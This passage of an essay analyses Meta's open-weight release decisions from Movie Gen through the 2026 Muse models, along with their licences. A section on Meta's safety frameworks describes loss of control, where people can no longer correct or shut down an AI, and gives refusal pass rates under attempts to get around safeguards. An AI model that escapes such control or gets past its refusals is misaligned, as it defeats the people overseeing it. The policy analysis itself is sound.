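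These models only produced text, and Europeans were no more likely than Americans to misuse them. Meta was protecting itself from legal risk or, as a critic might suspect, putting pressure on regulators. Either way, by 2024 factors other than a model's safety also determined who could download it.

### Movie Gen

Meta announced Movie Gen on 4 October 2024, two years after Make-A-Video. *Movie Gen* (Polyak, Zohar and colleagues, 2024) describes a video model with 30 billion parameters and an audio model with 13 billion. Together they turn a written description into a high-definition clip of up to 16 seconds, with sound effects and music but no speech. They can also edit an existing video from a typed instruction, or use a photograph of a person to generate a video of that person doing something new.

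The system makes such clips manageable by working on a compressed version of the video, reduced eightfold in height, width and time. Like Voicebox, it generates its output from random noise. Another network turns the result back into ordinary frames, and a final one enlarges them. The team trained the video model on roughly 100 million videos and a billion images.

Meta did not release Movie Gen's weights. Chris Cox, its chief product officer, wrote that "it's still expensive and generation time is too long", and that Meta would not be ready to release it as a product anytime soon (PetaPixel's *Meta Shows Off its ‘Industry-Leading’ AI Video Generator Called Movie Gen*). Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, ruled out a consumer version that year but said the company was "very much on the productization path" (Axios' *Meta unveils advanced video-creation AI*).

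Those are good reasons to delay an app that millions of people might use at Meta's expense, but they don't explain why Meta didn't let researchers download the model, since they would have paid for their own computing. Movie Gen wasn't too big to share either, as Meta had released a language model more than 13 times its size ten weeks earlier. If slowness was the problem, outside developers might have helped fix it, one of the benefits Zuckerberg had claimed for releasing Llama.

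The Movie Gen paper does not explain why Meta withheld the weights, or discuss releasing them. In a short passage on safety, Polyak and colleagues write that the models were for research and needed several improvements before deployment. They mention biases in the training data and promise that a deployed version would have filters to reject forbidden requests and videos. As with Make-A-Video's watermark, people who downloaded the model could have switched the filters off, but Meta did not give that as a reason for withholding the weights. TechRadar noted in *You'll want to try Meta's amazing new AI video generator* that Meta had not cited misuse, but guessed that it might have played a part.

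That guess is reasonable, because Movie Gen could put a real person into an invented scene from one photograph. The economic limit that Zuckerberg had described to Patel fits at least as well, because Meta intended Movie Gen for its own apps, which made it more like Instagram than like a server design. Both explanations may be true, but they are inferences, whereas Meta had stated its reason for withholding Voicebox.

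Meta shared more for Movie Gen than it had for Make-A-Video. Polyak and colleagues published a detailed account of the design and two sets of prompts for benchmarking video and audio generators. They also released many of Movie Gen's results without picking the best, because they had found it hard to compare systems from "a few cherry picked generations". Outsiders could run the same prompts through another model and compare the output fairly, but they could not try their own prompts on Movie Gen or look for faults that the benchmarks missed.

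Meta was less open about Movie Gen's training data than it had been about Make-A-Video's. Anyone could download the datasets used to train Make-A-Video, but Meta described Movie Gen's data only as a mixture of licensed and publicly available material. Other laboratories therefore could not have reproduced the training, even if they had enough money to copy the design.

Meta did let a few filmmakers use the model. Meta's *Partnering with Blumhouse, creators, and the entertainment industry* (2024) describes a pilot with the horror film company Blumhouse, which chose the directors Aneesh Chaganty and the Spurlock Sisters and the actor and director Casey Affleck. The filmmakers used generated clips in short films and told Meta's researchers what worked. This product testing was useful to Meta and may have helped the filmmakers, but it did not let independent researchers examine the weights.

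By contrast, Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, released the code and weights of its own video generator, HunyuanVideo, that December. According to *Open Video Gen Closes the Gap*, 60 people compared its output on 1,533 prompts with that of two commercial systems, Gen-3 and Luma 1.6, and preferred HunyuanVideo overall, though they liked Gen-3's picture quality better. Tencent's licence excluded anyone in the EU, the UK or South Korea, as well as developers with 100 million or more monthly users, a much lower limit than Llama's.

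Tencent's release of HunyuanVideo shows that a large company could release a competitive video model at that time, and that cost and slow generation did not prevent sharing the weights. It does not prove that Meta should have released Movie Gen, since Tencent may simply have accepted a risk that Meta would not. After December, withholding Movie Gen also did less to keep capable video generators from people who would misuse them.

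Meta extended the filmmaker pilot into 2025 and said it hoped to bring Movie Gen to its products. In June 2025 it added to its Meta AI app a tool that restyles short videos with preset prompts, which it said was inspired by Movie Gen. Meta seems never to have released Movie Gen's weights.

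## 2025 and 2026: closed Muse models and a partial return to open weights

### Llama 4 and the July 2025 statement

On 5 April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for download under another licence of its own. It also described a third, Behemoth, which had almost two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta had used Behemoth to help train Maverick, but it seems never to have released it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If that is right, Behemoth is weak evidence about Meta's release policy, because it was closer to a failed project than to a model Meta chose to withhold.

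At the end of July, Zuckerberg published an essay on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence and helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that he wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible, but that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Nolan added that companies also have a commercial reason to keep strong models private, because rivals can copy and adapt models they can download.

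Zuckerberg had made a similar exception when speaking to Patel in 2024, but he now applied it to what Meta was trying to build.

A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position had not changed. Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models, but it had never released everything and expected to train a mix of open and closed models. Two weeks later it released DINOv3, which, like the V-JEPA 2 model it had released in June, does not generate text, images or sound.

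### Release as a written procedure

By then Meta had started to write down how it made these decisions. In June 2023 two senators had asked whether it had any guidelines for when a model should not be public. Part of an answer came in the *Frontier AI Framework*, which Meta (2025) published on 3 February 2025, after signing a set of international safety commitments in May 2024. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

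Both documents deal only with catastrophes. The first covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The second adds loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as a small group with little training making a known chemical weapon. It then describes a "threat scenario", a way the outcome could happen, and tests whether the model has the abilities the scenario requires. Meta uses the results to place the model at one of three levels.

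| Level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk: stop development | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk: continue only with adequate safeguards |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
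| Moderate (or lower, in 2026) | No significant help: release | No substantial contribution: deploy |

The new labels are softer at the critical level. In 2025 Meta undertook to pause development while it investigated, but it can now continue if it judges the risks acceptable. At the high level, mostly the wording changed, because under the 2025 version staff also had to reduce the risk to moderate before Meta could release the model. Meta also made the critical level easier to reach by replacing "uniquely enables", which requires a model to be essential to a scenario, with "substantially contributes", which requires only that it be a material factor.

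The 2026 version is more specific about tests. In cybersecurity, Meta begins with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the puzzles in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and doesn't deploy it until it has taken harder tests. A model that then breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish, without setting off an alarm, would count as high risk.

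Meta rates the model for a particular kind of deployment, so the same model could be safe enough to host but too risky to release. On its own servers, Meta can filter requests, limit how many each person makes, check identities and keep logs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these controls and can also retrain it. For an open release, Meta therefore tests what the model can do after further training on dangerous subjects, and assumes that attackers will try to remove its safeguards through training. This reason for withholding weights is more developed than any Meta gave for Make-A-Video or Movie Gen.

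It is less clear how well a model's safeguards must survive such retraining. For biological weapons, for example, Meta requires a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to get around its refusals. A model could therefore respond unsafely to more than half of these attempts and still pass, although Meta may demand more where it sees greater danger. Meta sets no separate pass mark for retrained models.

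Withholding weights would do little to prevent loss of control, which Meta thinks may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use by its own staff.

The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk set the level, and either can approve deployment. The chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also presents Meta's new models to the press. A person in that position has reasons to want a launch to go ahead, though Meta promises to publish a report explaining the tests and the decision for each frontier model.

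In 2025 Meta wrote that, in line with the framework, it intended "to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". In the matching 2026 passage, Meta still praises openness and mentions sharing weights, but it no longer states that intention.

### Where voice cloning and fake video fit

Neither framework mentions voice cloning or fake video. The closest scenario in either is fraud on a huge scale. The 2026 version lists impersonation among the scammers' methods, but the abilities Meta gives as examples are moving money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of false profiles.

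The procedure probably wouldn't cover a model like Voicebox. Meta defines frontier AI as highly capable and general-purpose, and Voicebox was a small model that did one kind of work. The harms would often fall outside the procedure too, because Meta's definition of catastrophe requires devastation on a large scale. A faked call from a relative can ruin a family, and a sexual image made without consent can do lasting damage, but neither meets that definition.

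Meta acknowledges that other harms are serious and assigns them to safety processes that it doesn't describe in the framework. Its final decisions may also take other factors into account. Outsiders can therefore use the frameworks to check some of Meta's decisions about general-purpose models, but the frameworks are little help with the voice and video models that Meta had been most reluctant to share.

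### The hosted Muse models

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, a day after the date on the new framework. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it as the first of a family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division the company had formed in 2025. Muse Spark works with text and images, uses software tools and can coordinate several AI agents. Meta offered it only as a hosted model but said it might open later ones.

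By late October, Meta had released the weights of two models in the family:

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Hosted |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Hosted |
| Muse Image and Muse Video | July | Hosted |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Weights, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Hosted, with no decision on weights at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Hosted |
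| Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | 15 October | Weights, under the Muse Model License |

Muse Image came out in the same week as Muse Spark 1.1, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Meta did not mention weights when it launched the image and video models. This was consistent with how it had handled Movie Gen, but it gave outsiders even less information than Meta executives' 2024 remarks about cost and speed.

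Zuckerberg later came close to explaining the closed period. In August he wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was "up and running", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. By writing "resume", he acknowledged that Meta had stopped. The reason he suggested, that the new laboratory had needed time to get going, was unrelated to the dangers he had raised a year earlier.

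Meta's business had also changed since 2024, when it did not make its money by selling access to models. By October 2026 it had a hosted developer interface, the Meta Model API, and a coding tool with subscribers, Muse Code. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) offered the larger of its two new models only to those subscribers. Anyone who can download a model has less need to subscribe to it. Zuckerberg had told Patel that the decision to release would be harder if the model became the product, and Muse was now much closer to being the product. Meta has not given this commercial motive as its reason, so it is an inference, but it explains the hosted models at least as well as safety does.

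### Muse Glimmer and "The Future is for Everyone"

The return to open weights began on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that it is small enough to run on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta designed it for agents that work in the background on the user's own machine, and made it by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark 1.2.

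Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, with no limit on large companies and no list of forbidden uses. This was surprising because Meta had written its own terms for every Llama model since Llama 2 and had dropped Apache 2.0 when it released DINOv3. Glimmer had fewer conditions than Llama, but it was also far smaller than the best Llama models, and releasing it gave away less of what Meta could sell.

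On the same day Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words. It set out three principles: individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He argued that new ideas rarely come from established institutions alone, and gave the example of two brothers in a bicycle shop who believed that people could fly. He thought people like them would lose their chance if a few organizations controlled superintelligence.

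Zuckerberg therefore disagreed with people in AI who think the technology is so dangerous that only a few trusted institutions should control it. He argued that concentrating so much power is itself dangerous, because history gives little reason to expect an absolute power to stay benevolent. In 2024 his argument had relied on governments and large institutions to hold off criminals, but this time he put more weight on the danger from the institutions themselves.

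That danger is real, and open weights do reduce it. But, as with voice fraud, a balance of power does not protect people from every threat. A hospital cannot use AI to quickly stop a new pathogen from spreading once somebody has released it. Meta recognizes this in its own framework, where it treats wider access to weapons expertise as the danger and doesn't assume that everyone else's access will offset it.

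The essay is also hard to reconcile with Meta's hosted models, because a person who uses Muse through an app depends on Meta for access, prices and rules, just as a customer of OpenAI depends on OpenAI. Zuckerberg distinguished Meta from its rivals by saying that it builds for individuals. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that he wrote that most other laboratories focus on companies, governments and other institutions. But individuals would need the weights to have control over the models built for them, and Zuckerberg promised only "some" open models.

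Press reactions were mixed. eWeek described the announcements as a return to the strategy that had once set Meta apart. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta's commitment to open weights had "blurred" over the previous year as it mixed open releases with proprietary ones. The full headline of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) called Meta's AI strategy "struggling". Ars Technica also reported that Meta had promised to open the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

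### Muse Spark Open

Meta kept that promise about nine weeks later, releasing Muse Spark Open on 15 October. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at each step. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run at home on two linked Mac Studio computers, though that setup is expensive.

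Meta gave the open version extra safety training for use without a hosted model's filters, but still advised developers to add their own safeguards. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, quoted this advice from Meta's documentation in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). He estimated that the extra training lowered the model's score by about one point on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of ability. Some observers had suspected that the open model was a newer version, 1.3, badly damaged by the safety training, but Lambert thought it was much more likely a lightly adjusted 1.2.

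Meta said it had tested Muse Spark Open for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". It called this framework the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework but did not explain in the announcement how it related to the April framework. Meta published detailed results with the model and promised a full evaluation report "soon". If that report revealed a serious problem, Meta could not recall the weights.

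There is a good argument that the release added little danger, because people could already download stronger models when Meta made its decision. Lambert ranked Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models released that summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Leaving aside Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, he counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than the best Western one. Manning had defended LLaMA similarly by pointing to Falcon, but Falcon was not yet available when Meta released LLaMA.

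The argument isn't enough under Meta's own rules, though, because in the April framework Meta measures a model's contribution to cyberattacks against what people could do without any frontier AI. By that standard, a rival's dangerous release would not justify one by Meta.

Lambert welcomed the model as the strongest American open one "by quite some margin", and thought it had cut the distance between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. His main criticism was of the licence. Meta described its terms as "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model free of charge. Lambert listed the conditions:

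- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the model in products.
- Users must follow a list of acceptable uses.
- The conditions extend to modified versions and to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs to train other models.

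Companies may still use it for internal research and applications. But the revenue limit affects far more businesses than Llama's limit on the largest technology companies, because a great many businesses have $240 million in yearly revenue. The condition on outputs also removes some of the freedom Meta gave developers with Llama 3.1. Lambert explained that other makers of open models use revenue limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn from their models. If Meta has the same aim, the licence lets it publish weights and still charge some of the businesses that profit from them. Lambert expected many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations, but he thought such a complicated licence was an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

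Muse Spark Open was also no longer close to Meta's best model. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out on 2 September, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights. Wang said that version 1.3 was ahead of any current Chinese model, a claim Constantin thought hard to check. If Wang was right, the argument that people could already download something better would not have applied to version 1.3. Constantin also pointed out that the EU's AI Act gives Meta little reward for openness at this level. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not models that it classes as a systemic risk, which the most advanced ones are likely to be.

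Three days before the open release, Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full as its most capable models. In the announcement of Muse Spark Open, it wrote that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". For weights, this was true only if "the best" excluded Wonder. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Wonder proprietary and that Wang had cited security and performance. "Security" might refer to preventing misuse or to protecting what Meta had called its "core intellectual property" in 2023. Strong performance could make a model more dangerous to release or more valuable to sell.
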